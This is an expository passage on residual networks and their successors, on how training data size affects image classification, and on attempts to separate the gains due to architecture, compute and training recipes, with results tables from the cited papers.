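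The ResNet entry that won the 2015 contest combined six networks of different depths and had a top-5 error of 3.57%. Only two of the networks had 152 layers, because the team had not trained more by the deadline.

Adding layers to a ResNet did not always reduce its error. On CIFAR-10, the test error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% in the best run with 110, but rose to 7.93% with 1,202. The 1,202-layer network's training error was below 0.1%. This time the team blamed overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 small training images.

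### The gradient through a stack of blocks

A few months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, analysed what happens when many residual blocks follow one another. If nothing comes after the addition, block l computes

x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)

Inserting this into the next block, and so on up to block L, gives

x_L = x_l + F_l(x_l) + F_{l+1}(x_{l+1}) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

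The output is the early value plus a sum of corrections. With E for the loss, the chain rule then gives

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l [F_l(x_l) + … + F_{L−1}(x_{L−1})])

Because of the 1, the gradient from the end of the network reaches block l without passing through any weights. In a plain network, the gradient has to pass through every layer in between, and each can shrink it.

People sometimes read too much into the derivation. It assumes that every shortcut passes its input on unchanged and that nothing follows the addition. In the 2015 design a ReLU follows, and on ImageNet the shortcuts change shape in three places, so the formula holds only approximately. The second term could also become very large, or it could cancel the 1. He and colleagues argue that cancellation is unlikely to happen for every image in a batch, which is plausible but not proven. More importantly, in 2015 the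 team had measured healthy gradients in the plain networks that degraded, so a guarantee against vanishing gradients can't be the whole explanation for ResNet's better training.

Experiments support the practical advice to leave the shortcuts unchanged. The team modified the shortcuts of a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, which originally had a median CIFAR-10 error of 6.61% over five runs. When each shortcut halved its input, the direct part of the gradient shrank by a factor of 2⁵⁴, and training failed. With a 1 by 1 convolution on every shortcut, the error was 12.22%. These convolutions could learn to pass their input on unchanged, so the modified network could represent everything the original could. Its training error was still higher, which means the harm came from optimization. The same convolutions had slightly helped the 34-layer network on ImageNet, so this problem appears only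 with many blocks.

The 2016 revision also moves batch normalization and the ReLU in front of each convolution, so that nothing follows the addition. This "pre-activation" block made the most difference in extremely deep networks:

| Network | Test | Original block | Pre-activation block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 layers | CIFAR-10 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| 1,001 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7.61% | 4.92% |
| 152 layers | ImageNet, top-1, one 320-pixel crop | 21.3% | 21.1% |
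| 200 layers | ImageNet, top-1, one 320-pixel crop | 21.8% | 20.7% |

Easier optimization accounts for only part of these gains. The new block gave the 1,001-layer network a much lower training loss. It gave the 164-layer network a slightly higher training loss but a lower test error, which suggests that the new order of operations also reduces overfitting. On ImageNet, the original 200-layer network fitted the training images better than the 152-layer one but was less accurate, so the original block's problem at that depth was overfitting rather than degradation.

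### Highway Networks

In May 2015, seven months before ResNet, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, presented another way to carry values past many layers. They worked at IDSIA, the institute behind DanNet. A highway layer computes

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

Here H is an ordinary layer and T is a gate, a learned function with values between 0 and 1. When T is near 0, the layer copies its input, and when T is near 1, it behaves like an ordinary layer. The idea comes from the LSTM, a recurrent network that uses gates to keep information over many time steps. At the start of training, a negative bias keeps T near 0, so most values pass through unchanged.

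The full paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), followed in July. It compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, with about the same number of parameters per layer and 100 random training settings for each type. The plain networks became much harder to train as depth increased, while the highway networks did not, and at 100 layers the best highway network's loss was more than a hundred times lower. The Swiss team therefore documented both the problem and a remedy before the ResNet paper appeared.

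"Training Very Deep Networks" did not show that great depth makes an image classifier more accurate. Its 19-layer highway network had an average error of 7.72% on CIFAR-10, while a thinner 32-layer one had 8.80%. ResNet-110 reached 6.61% with fewer parameters than the 19-layer highway network. The highway network papers contain no ImageNet results.

The general formula for a highway network, y = T · H(x) + C · x, becomes a residual block if both gates, T and C, equal 1, and people often describe ResNet as a highway network with its gates open. However, the Swiss team behind highway networks trained them with C = 1 − T, so opening one gate closes the other. Setting both gates to one half gives half the output of a residual block, and He and colleagues found that this raised the error of the 110-layer network from 6.61% to 12.35%. With learned gates, the lowest error was 8.70%, and the results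 depended heavily on the starting bias. He and colleagues, who also designed ResNet, tried eleven starting values, but the Swiss team might have tuned the gates better.

Credit for residual learning is still disputed. Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, gives a timeline of the idea and notes that a paper on residual learning is the most cited scientific article of the century. According to akmaier's summary in *Five Months in Munich*, Schmidhuber traces residual learning from 1991 through the LSTM and Highway Networks to ResNet. A survey, *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024), objects that ResNet had a different motivation and that a highway network is unlikely to open all its gates, because each gate has its own learned parameters. *ResNet* (2025) says Highway Networks directly inspired the design, but the 2015 ResNet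 paper cites them as concurrent work.

The ResNet paper calls the Swiss team's highway networks "concurrent" work, which is a stretch because they were published seven months earlier. The Swiss team has the better claim to having first trained 100-layer feedforward networks with paths that carry values forward. The Microsoft team removed the gates from these paths, which made the method simpler and, in its tests, more accurate. It also showed on ImageNet that the added depth was useful.

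### Why residual connections help

One explanation for why residual connections make very deep networks easier to train is that they make it easy for a block to pass its input on unchanged. *Learning Identity Mappings with Residual Gates* (2016) notes that a residual layer does this when its weights are zero, whereas a plain layer has to learn the identity matrix. For evidence, the ResNet team measured the outputs of the 3 by 3 layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10. These were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks, so each layer changed the signal only a little. This fits the explanation, but it describes networks after training and doesn't show that small changes made them easier to train. Training also starts from random weights, so even a residual layer has to learn to pass its input on unchanged.

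Another explanation is that a very deep ResNet trains well because it behaves like a collection of much shallower networks. At each block a signal can go through F or around it, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. In the 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, about 96% of the paths go through F between 20 and 34 times, but the gradient may depend mostly on much shorter paths. For example, if F passed on a tenth of the gradient each time, the paths that contributed most would go through F only about five times.

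Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble of the many routes through its blocks. They removed single blocks from a trained ResNet and found that its error hardly changed, whereas removing a layer from VGG ruined its predictions. In highway networks, the effect varies more from layer to layer. When Srivastava and colleagues closed the gates of one layer at a time in a network trained on MNIST, the error rose significantly for any of the early layers. Veit's experiment shows that a trained ResNet does not depend on every block, but the routes share weights and train together, so they are not an ensemble in the usual sense. The result would also follow if each block made only a small correction, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

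The third proposal is that residual connections make the loss surface smoother. In 2018, Hao Li and colleagues took trained 56-layer networks with and without these connections, moved the weights in two random directions, and plotted the loss at each point. The plot was a fairly smooth bowl with the connections and very jagged without them. Gradient descent works better on a smooth surface because the slope at one point is a good guide to the loss nearby. But the plot shows only two directions in a space of some 850,000 parameters, and the smoothness may itself result from small corrections or short paths.

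Researchers have also compared a ResNet to a differential equation, because x + F(x) has the same form as one step of Euler's method for solving such equations numerically. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2017), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggest instead that successive blocks refine the same estimate, which would explain why removing one has little effect on accuracy.

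Why residual connections help was still an open question in 2026. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), a paper on the Muon training algorithm, lists the easy-identity, short-path and differential-equation accounts without choosing between them. It emphasizes the simpler point that later layers receive both the original input and the block's output. Most of these explanations are compatible. The best-supported claim is still the narrow one from 2015 and 2016, that unmodified shortcuts let gradient descent find good solutions that it does not find in deep plain networks.

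### ResNeXt and SENet

ResNeXt, from 2016, changes the middle layer of the bottleneck block. It divides the channels into groups, and each filter takes input only from its own group, much as the filters in three of AlexNet's layers had taken input only from the maps on their own processor. The weights saved this way make room for a wider layer. A typical block reduces 256 channels to 128, divides these into 32 groups of four, and then restores 256:

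256 × 128 + 32 × (3 × 3 × 4 × 4) + 128 × 256 = 70,144 weights

This is almost the same as the original block's 69,632 parameters, but the middle layer has twice as many channels. Xie, Girshick and colleagues, who designed ResNeXt, reported a single-crop top-1 error of 22.2% for the 50-layer version, compared with 23.9% for ResNet-50. ResNeXt is easier to adjust than Inception, which also splits its computation into branches, because all of ResNeXt's branches are alike.

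SENet, the basis of the winning entry in 2017, adds a small "squeeze-and-excitation" module to each block. An ordinary convolution computes each output from a small patch of its input, so it can't adjust a feature according to the rest of the picture. The module first averages each channel over the whole grid, which turns 256 feature maps into 256 numbers. Two small fully connected layers, with a ReLU between them, reduce these to 16 numbers and expand them back to 256. A sigmoid turns the results into factors between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies each channel by its factor before the residual addition. The network can therefore weaken a channel for one photograph but not for another.

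For 256 channels, the module has 2 × 256 × 16 = 8,192 weights, not counting biases. Putting one in every block of ResNet-50 adds about 2.5 million weights, a tenth of the network's size, but increases computation by well under 1%, because the layers work on one number per channel instead of a whole grid. The module multiplies by its factors inside F, so the shortcut still passes its input on unchanged. Hu and colleagues, who designed SENet, reported that the modules reduced ResNet-50's top-1 error from 24.8% to 23.3% in their own training runs. The largest network in their 2017 entry combined these modules with a modified ResNeXt.

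## What more training images add

The contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs may have made it possible to train a large network at all, but more data does not explain why the winners improved from AlexNet to ResNet. ImageNet-1k did not change after 2012, yet the winning top-5 error fell from 16.4% to 3.6% by 2015. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, point out that processors and networks kept growing while the largest training set stayed the same size. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, therefore attribute none of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to data.

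### Training on part of ImageNet-1k

Training a network on only part of a dataset shows how much it depends on the number of images. In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) trained ResNets on random subsets of ImageNet-1k. They compared four depths and found that 200 layers worked best at every dataset size. They also tuned the training for small subsets, so poor tuning does not explain the low scores. The image counts below are rounded.

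| Share of ImageNet-1k | Images | Images per class | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,800 | 13 | 23.1% | 55.9% |
| 2% | 25,600 | 26 | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| 5% | 64,000 | 64 | 50.6% | 24.8% |
| 10% | 128,000 | 128 | 62.5% | 16.1% |
| 20% | 256,000 | 256 | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 641,000 | 641 | 75.9% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 1,281,000 | 1,281 | 80.2% | 4.8% |

Each doubling of the training data adds about 12 points of top-1 accuracy up to a tenth of the full set, while the last doubling adds 4.3. Caltech 101 was usually used with 15 to 30 training images per class, which roughly matches the first two rows, although its classes were fewer and easier.

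The table also shows that a network doesn't always need 1.2 million images to beat hand-designed features. In 2012 the best entry with hand-designed features had a top-5 error of 26.2% after training on all the images, and this ResNet does slightly better with a twentieth of them. With a tenth, it beats a single AlexNet trained on all of them (18.2%). AlexNet, which had no residual connections or batch normalization, probably needed far more images than a ResNet to beat the hand-designed methods, but this experiment doesn't show how many.

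Better methods for small datasets recover part of the lost accuracy. *2nd Place Solution for ICCV 2021 VIPriors Image Classification Challenge* (2022) describes a recipe for training on about 8% of ImageNet-1k. The resulting accuracy approached that of a ResNet-50 trained on all the images, but was still about 13 points below that of the best networks trained on the full set.

Some of the benefit of the full set comes from the photographs rather than their labels. Hénaff and colleagues also tried self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images without human labels. Their network learned to predict the features of one patch from the patches around it and to pick out the right answer among wrong ones. It trained this way on all of ImageNet-1k before the team used labels to train a classifier. With 1% of the labels, top-1 accuracy was 52.7% instead of 23.1%. With half of them it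 was 81.2%, above the ordinary ResNet's score with all of them. The self-supervised system had over 500 million parameters, against about 60 million for the ResNet, but a network of that size trained on labels alone reached only 80.3%.

### More classes or more images per class

With a fixed number of images, a dataset can have many classes with few images each, or fewer classes with more images each. Researchers have mostly studied this choice through pre-training, in which a network trained on one large dataset becomes the starting point for another task. Early studies disagreed about whether the number of classes or the number of images per class mattered more, according to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018).

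In *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied both the number of classes and the number of images per class. They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each of a range of ImageNet-1k subsets, which had 1,000 to 100,000 images and 2 to 1,000 classes. They then froze each network and trained only a new final layer on each of six other datasets, including ones of flowers, aircraft and indoor scenes. They repeated every experiment five times. For a given total number of images, accuracy on these datasets was highest with an intermediate number of classes.

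Their theory gives a reason. With K classes and n images per class, it puts an upper limit on the error on the new task. If the total N = K · n is fixed, the part of this limit that depends on the split is

a/√K + b/√n

where a and b depend on the source of the images and on the new task. Too few classes make the first term large, and too few images per class the second. The sum is smallest at

K = (a/b) · √N and n = (b/a) · √N

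so the best ratio K/n is (a/b)², whatever the size of the dataset. If 100 classes of 100 images were the best way to use 10,000 images, for example, 1,000 classes of 1,000 would be the best way to use a million. A team could thus find the ratio cheaply on a small sample before collecting a large dataset. Choosing the number of classes this way improved accuracy by about two points on average. The formula minimizes an upper limit and not the error itself, however, and the main experiments stopped at 100,000 images and used a small network.

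### Hundreds of millions of images

Google's JFT-300M has about 300 million images in 18,291 categories. A program assigned 375 million labels to them using text and signals from the web, links between pages, and the behaviour of users. About 20% of these labels are wrong. For instance, some images of tortoises ended up mixed with images of tortoiseshell glasses. The categories are also very uneven in size, with over two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

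Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on JFT-300M for two months on 50 graphics processors, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on ImageNet-1k. It reached 79.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Pretraining on more than 200 times as many images thus raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while retraining on ImageNet-1k with Google's settings had raised it by 1.1 points over the 76.4% scored by the version that ResNet's designers released. The team considered its result an underestimate because it had based its training settings on experience with a million images and stopped after four passes over the data.

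A collection as large as JFT-300M may contain the test images. Sun and colleagues found near-duplicates in it for 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 11%. Removing these from the test changed no score by more than 0.1 points. A later paper from Facebook puts the overlap at 1.78%. That is also the share of validation images with near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set (890 of 50,000), so the paper probably copied the wrong figure.

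Sun and colleagues pre-trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images and tested them on finding objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Their more influential finding was that the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling added about the same amount. They also compared two sets of 30 million images, one labelled only with classes that matched ImageNet's and one with all 18,291 classes. The detection scores were almost equal (31.2 and 31.9), which suggested that extra images mattered more than extra classes.

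### Billions of Instagram photographs

In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook used a still larger source, training networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs. They used WordNet to merge hashtags with the same meaning but did little other cleaning. A ResNeXt with 193 million parameters scored 79.6% when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, and 84.2% after pre-training on 940 million photographs whose hashtags matched the ImageNet classes. Larger networks scored no higher when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but after pre-training on Instagram photographs the largest reached 85.4%.

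Accuracy again rose almost in line with the logarithm of the number of images, from 3.5 million to about a billion. Between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images it rose more slowly than this, even on tests with 5,000 and 9,000 ImageNet classes, where there was still much room for improvement. Mahajan and colleagues suspected that their networks were too small for so many images.

Wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. When the team replaced 10% of the hashtags with random ones, accuracy fell by less than one point, and at 25% it fell by about two. The choice of images and hashtags mattered more. Drawing rare hashtags more often than they occur on Instagram improved accuracy by 5 to 6 points. A linear classifier scored 83.3% on ImageNet-1k with features from the 940 million matched photographs, and only 83.6% with features from all 3.5 billion photographs and 17,000 hashtags. On 9,000 ImageNet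 classes, however, the 17,000 hashtags beat the matched ones by about seven points. More training categories therefore help when the new task also has many categories. Sun and colleagues could not have seen this on COCO, which has only 80.

More training images did not improve results on every task. Networks located people's joints slightly less accurately when trained on the matched Instagram images than when trained on ImageNet-1k (65.3% against 67.0%), perhaps because hashtags label what a picture contains but not where it appears.

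### What a tenfold increase buys

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) provide a cleaner comparison because they pre-trained one design on three datasets. The model was a ResNet-152 with 928 million parameters and four times the usual number of channels. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, it scored 81.30% with pre-training on ImageNet-1k (1.28 million images), 85.39% with ImageNet-21k (the full collection of 14.2 million images) and 87.54% with JFT-300M.

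If accuracy rose exactly with the logarithm of the number of images, every tenfold increase would add the same number of points. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases behind it gives

ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k: (85.39 − 81.30) / log₁₀(14.2 / 1.28) = 4.09 / 1.05 ≈ 3.9 points

ImageNet-21k to JFT-300M: (87.54 − 85.39) / log₁₀(300 / 14.2) = 2.15 / 1.32 ≈ 1.6 points

Within ImageNet-1k, going from a tenth of the images to all of them raised the ResNet-200's accuracy by 17.7 points. So the logarithmic rule holds only over a limited range, and on ImageNet-1k the gain from a tenfold increase keeps shrinking. Having fewer errors left to remove explains only part of this, because the larger datasets also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors per tenfold increase, about 21% in the first step and 11% in the second.

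The added images were also less useful individually. Most images in ImageNet-21k show things outside the 1,000 classes, and many labels in JFT-300M are wrong. The test's own labels also limit how much improvement it can measure. When people reviewed the mistakes of the JFT-trained network, they clearly preferred the official label in only 19% of cases.

Training on more images also takes more computation. The three networks processed about 115 million, 1.3 billion and 12 billion images in training, counting repeats. When Kolesnikov and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21k with only the computation that is standard for ImageNet-1k, the result was worse than with ImageNet-1k. On JFT-300M, accuracy seemed to have stopped improving after eight GPU-weeks, but it had clearly improved after eight GPU-months. A team with less computation available could easily have concluded that the extra data was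 useless.

Better data can help even when the number of images is the same. Google later built JFT-3B, with nearly three billion images and about 30,000 labels. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that a network trained on JFT-3B was already ahead of one trained on JFT-300M before either had seen an image twice. The larger set's advantage must therefore have come partly from which images it contained or how Google had labelled them.

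### The vision transformer

In 2020, a different kind of network made the amount of data a central question. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, a design for processing text, and applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector. It adds a learned vector for the patch's position and then relates the patches to one another by attention. In each attention step, the network computes three vectors from every patch i, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and outputs

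output_i = Σ_j softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d) · v_j

where d is the length of the query. The softmax turns the match between patch i's query and every patch's key into weights. Each patch thus receives a weighted average of information from the whole image, and the weights depend on what the patches contain. Like a ResNet, the network has a residual connection around each block.

Unlike convolution, attention can link any two patches from the start, so the network has to learn from examples which patches are related. This flexibility makes it easier to overfit a small dataset. In trained Vision Transformers, nearby patches had similar position vectors, so the network had learned the layout of the image during training.

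The table compares top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k after pre-training on each dataset. ViT-B has 86 million parameters and ViT-L has 307 million.

| Pre-training data | ResNet (Big Transfer) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 81.30% | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| ImageNet-21k | 85.39% | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| JFT-300M | 87.54% | 84.15% | 87.12% |

When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, the larger ViT scores lower than the smaller one and almost five points lower than the ResNet. When trained on JFT-300M, it nearly matches the ResNet. With larger input images and averaged weights, it reaches 87.76%, slightly above the ResNet, using about 7% of the ResNet's computation. An even larger ViT scores 88.55%.

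These networks differ in size and training, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained ViTs and ResNets that required similar amounts of computation on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings for every subset. With 9 million images, ViT-B/32 did much worse than a ResNet-50, but with 90 million or more it did better. The same happened with a larger pair. When trained on all of JFT-300M, ViTs needed a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy over five datasets.

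### Convolutional networks with the same resources

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues challenge many researchers' conclusion that convolution is best for small datasets and attention for large ones. They argue that most comparisons used the original ResNet, by then an old design, and gave the transformers much more computation. They pre-trained NFNets, newer convolutional networks without batch normalization, on a version of JFT with about four billion images.

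| Network | Type | Pre-training cost (TPU-v4 core hours) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A further change to the fine-tuning raised the NFNet to 90.4%. The best NFNet without extra images had scored 86.8%, so convolutional networks gained from large datasets too. The match in compute is approximate. Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' hours by running the transformers' code on the newer chips, which suit NFNets well, and they note that NFNets do less well on other hardware. The transformers had also trained on JFT-3B instead of the four-billion-image set. Still, differences of a tenth of a point at similar compute are little evidence that convolutional networks stop benefiting from data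 sooner. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reached a similar conclusion with public data. After pre-training on the full ImageNet, its convolutional ConvNeXt did as well as or better than Microsoft's Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer, of similar size.

The transformer's weakness on small datasets was also partly due to how it was trained. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists 83.1% accuracy for DeiT-B, a vision transformer with the same 86 million parameters as ViT-B/16 but a newer training recipe, trained on ImageNet-1k alone. That is 5.2 points higher than the original ViT-B/16 without extra data, and nearly as large as the 6.1 points ViT-B/16 gained from pre-training on eleven times as many images. A convolutional NFNet still scored higher without extra data, at 86.0%, but it had more than four times as many parameters and used larger images.

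New training recipes also let ResNets use more data. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) reports 86.2% accuracy for an updated ResNet trained on ImageNet-1k and 130 million images labelled by another network. That network was 88.4% accurate, so the ResNet was learning partly from a better classifier, not just from more photographs.

### When the network is too small

A larger dataset may show little or no benefit if the network is too small. In the study by Sun and colleagues, JFT-300M improved object detection by about three points with a ResNet-152 but by less than two with a ResNet-50. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 could do worse after pre-training on JFT-300M than on ImageNet-21k, which has a twentieth as many images.

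*Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning* (Bridge, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. They trained a vision transformer with only 4.8 million parameters to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it to separate pets from their background. With 250 labelled pet pictures and no pre-training, the overlap between its predictions and the true outlines was 43.7 out of 100. It rose to 52.7 with 45,000 pre-training images, 55.9 with 100,000 and 57.1 with 200,000. With 6,000 labelled pictures, pre-training on 200,000 images added only 3.7 points. Bridge and colleagues think the network's size, not the data, probably explains the slowdown beyond 100,000 images. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether a network twenty or a hundred times larger would stop improving at the same point.

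Bridge and colleagues also found that an extra round of training on labelled images can lower the later score. Between the two stages, they trained the network to sort about 14,000 photographs into six kinds of scene, such as forests and buildings. The score fell in every setting, for example by 3.8 points with 45,000 pre-training images and 250 pet pictures. Sorting whole pictures requires little information about where things are, which the network needs for drawing outlines. A larger network might have learned to sort scenes without losing that information, but they did not test one.

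## How much came from architecture, compute and training methods

The training images stayed the same from AlexNet to ResNet, but ResNet-50 has a different architecture, needs about five times as many multiplications per image, and was trained with a different recipe. The recipe is everything about training except the architecture, such as the optimizer, the learning rate schedule and the image distortions. A published score depends on the architecture, compute and recipe, and also on the test method. The 2015 ResNet-50 has a top-1 accuracy of 77.1% when its predictions are averaged over ten crops of each image, but 75.3% with a single crop.

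*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) describes accuracy as depending on architecture, training and noise, including the luck of picking the best of many runs. Ideally, researchers would find the best training recipe for each architecture before comparing them, but this would take far too much compute. Most papers therefore compare a new network with the published scores of older ones, which may have been trained with weaker recipes.

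### A statistical estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to separate the causes statistically, using 124 networks tested on ImageNet-1k. Few papers report their total compute, so the two researchers estimated it, mostly from the architecture, the number of images and the number of passes over them. They left out re-implementations of older networks and designs found by automated search. Their formula for top-1 accuracy P, without its noise term, is

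P = σ(C) · σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(images)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The two factors multiply, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

The credit each cause gets depends on the order in which one adds them. For a network three years newer than AlexNet with six times its compute, as is roughly true of ResNet-50, the formula gives 72.3%, compared with 60.7% for AlexNet, a gain of 11.6 points.

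| Order | Gain from newer methods | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Newer methods first | 8.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Compute first | 7.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Average | 7.6 points | 4.1 points |

This average is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here it gives 65% to newer methods and 35% to compute. With data as a third cause there are six possible orders, and the calculation averages over all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's own results are:

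| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | None |
| AlexNet to BiT-L (Big Transfer with JFT-300M) | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |

Better methods therefore mattered more in the early years, while compute and data mattered more later. The paper's table lists a 23.7-point reduction in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but other rows imply a reduction of 13.8 points.

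In the formula, the year stands for anything that let newer networks do better with the same compute and images. There is no separate term for architecture or training methods, so the 64.9% is not the share due to architecture. Any other network from 2015 with ResNet-50's compute would get the same figure, whether or not it had residual connections.

The estimate is also imprecise. Dividing the coefficients gives the time better methods take to halve the compute needed for a given accuracy, which is ln 2 · 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over that interval, a year of better methods would be worth anywhere from a 1.4-fold to an eightfold increase in compute. The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, because there were too few early networks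 to tell whether it sped up or slowed down.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that teams choose how much compute to use after they have seen how well their method works, which can bias the estimate. If teams with better methods also use more compute, some of the gains from methods are attributed to compute, and progress in methods is underestimated. If better methods lead teams to use less compute, it is overestimated. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. The note deals with a similar study of language models, and the size of the error depends on how much the teams' methods differ, but the objection applies to almost any estimate based on published results, including this one.

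### Compute needed for a fixed accuracy

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained public versions of well-known networks and measured the compute each needed to match their AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. By 2019, the compute needed to reach that accuracy had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months.

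EfficientNet-B0, whose basic design came from an automated search, took the least compute to train. It needed 22 times fewer passes over the images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet had already reduced the total by a factor of 4.3, because it needed only an eleventh as many passes as AlexNet, although each pass took more operations. VGG and ResNet never held the record for the least compute. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any given accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

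These factors also include some effects of training. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly for most later networks but kept AlexNet's original sudden drops. The smoother schedule alone often made a network two to four times as efficient by this measure. The result also depends on how long AlexNet's team trained it. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if the team had stopped there, the factor would have been 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown credit the savings to sparser connections, batch normalization, residual connections, automated search and better-chosen network sizes, based mostly on the claims of the networks' designers and a few tests of their own.

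The chosen accuracy matters too. With an easy target, an old network can catch up by using somewhat more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. With a hard one, the old network may need an enormous amount or may never get there. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time for several targets:

| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
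| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, but nearly all the difference comes from the last row. In their formula σ(C) is at most 1, so a network with 2012 methods and AlexNet's images can't exceed σ(1.783), or 85.6%, however much compute it uses. This ceiling probably explains the sudden change between 84% and 88%. The choice of target matters much less at lower accuracies. When Hernandez and Brown repeated their calculation for ResNet-50's accuracy, they got 17 months instead of 16.

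Hernandez and Brown's low accuracy target can't explain much of the gap between their 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu's nine, although Erdil and Besiroglu partly attribute the gap to it. Their own table gives 7.7 months for a target close to AlexNet's accuracy. The two studies also counted different networks and different kinds of improvement, and 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months.

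### Retraining the same ResNet

Retraining the same architecture with a different recipe is a more reliable way to measure the recipe's effect. Wightman and colleagues did this with PyTorch's version of ResNet-50, which differs from the original in one small detail of how it downsamples its feature maps. PyTorch's standard recipe gives 76.1% top-1 accuracy, and their best recipe gives 80.4% on images of the same size, with no extra data.

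Most of the new techniques make the training images harder to classify or the network's predictions less confident. Mixup blends two photographs into one, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Wightman and colleagues labeled these combined images as containing both objects, instead of dividing a single label between them. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and color shifts. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Stochastic depth skips randomly chosen residual blocks during training.

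The best recipe also makes 600 passes over the images instead of 90, so some of the 4.3-point gain may come from extra compute. But a shorter version, which makes 100 passes with training images of 160 by 160 pixels, still reaches 78.1% with a little over half the compute of the standard recipe. This suggests that better training methods help even without more compute.

Wightman and colleagues also trained other architectures with the 600-pass recipe:

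| Network | Older recipe | New recipe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.5% | 1.7 points |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 76.4% | 3.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 4.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 82.0% | 3.7 points |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 80.5% | 2.9 points |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 80.0% | 3.3 points |

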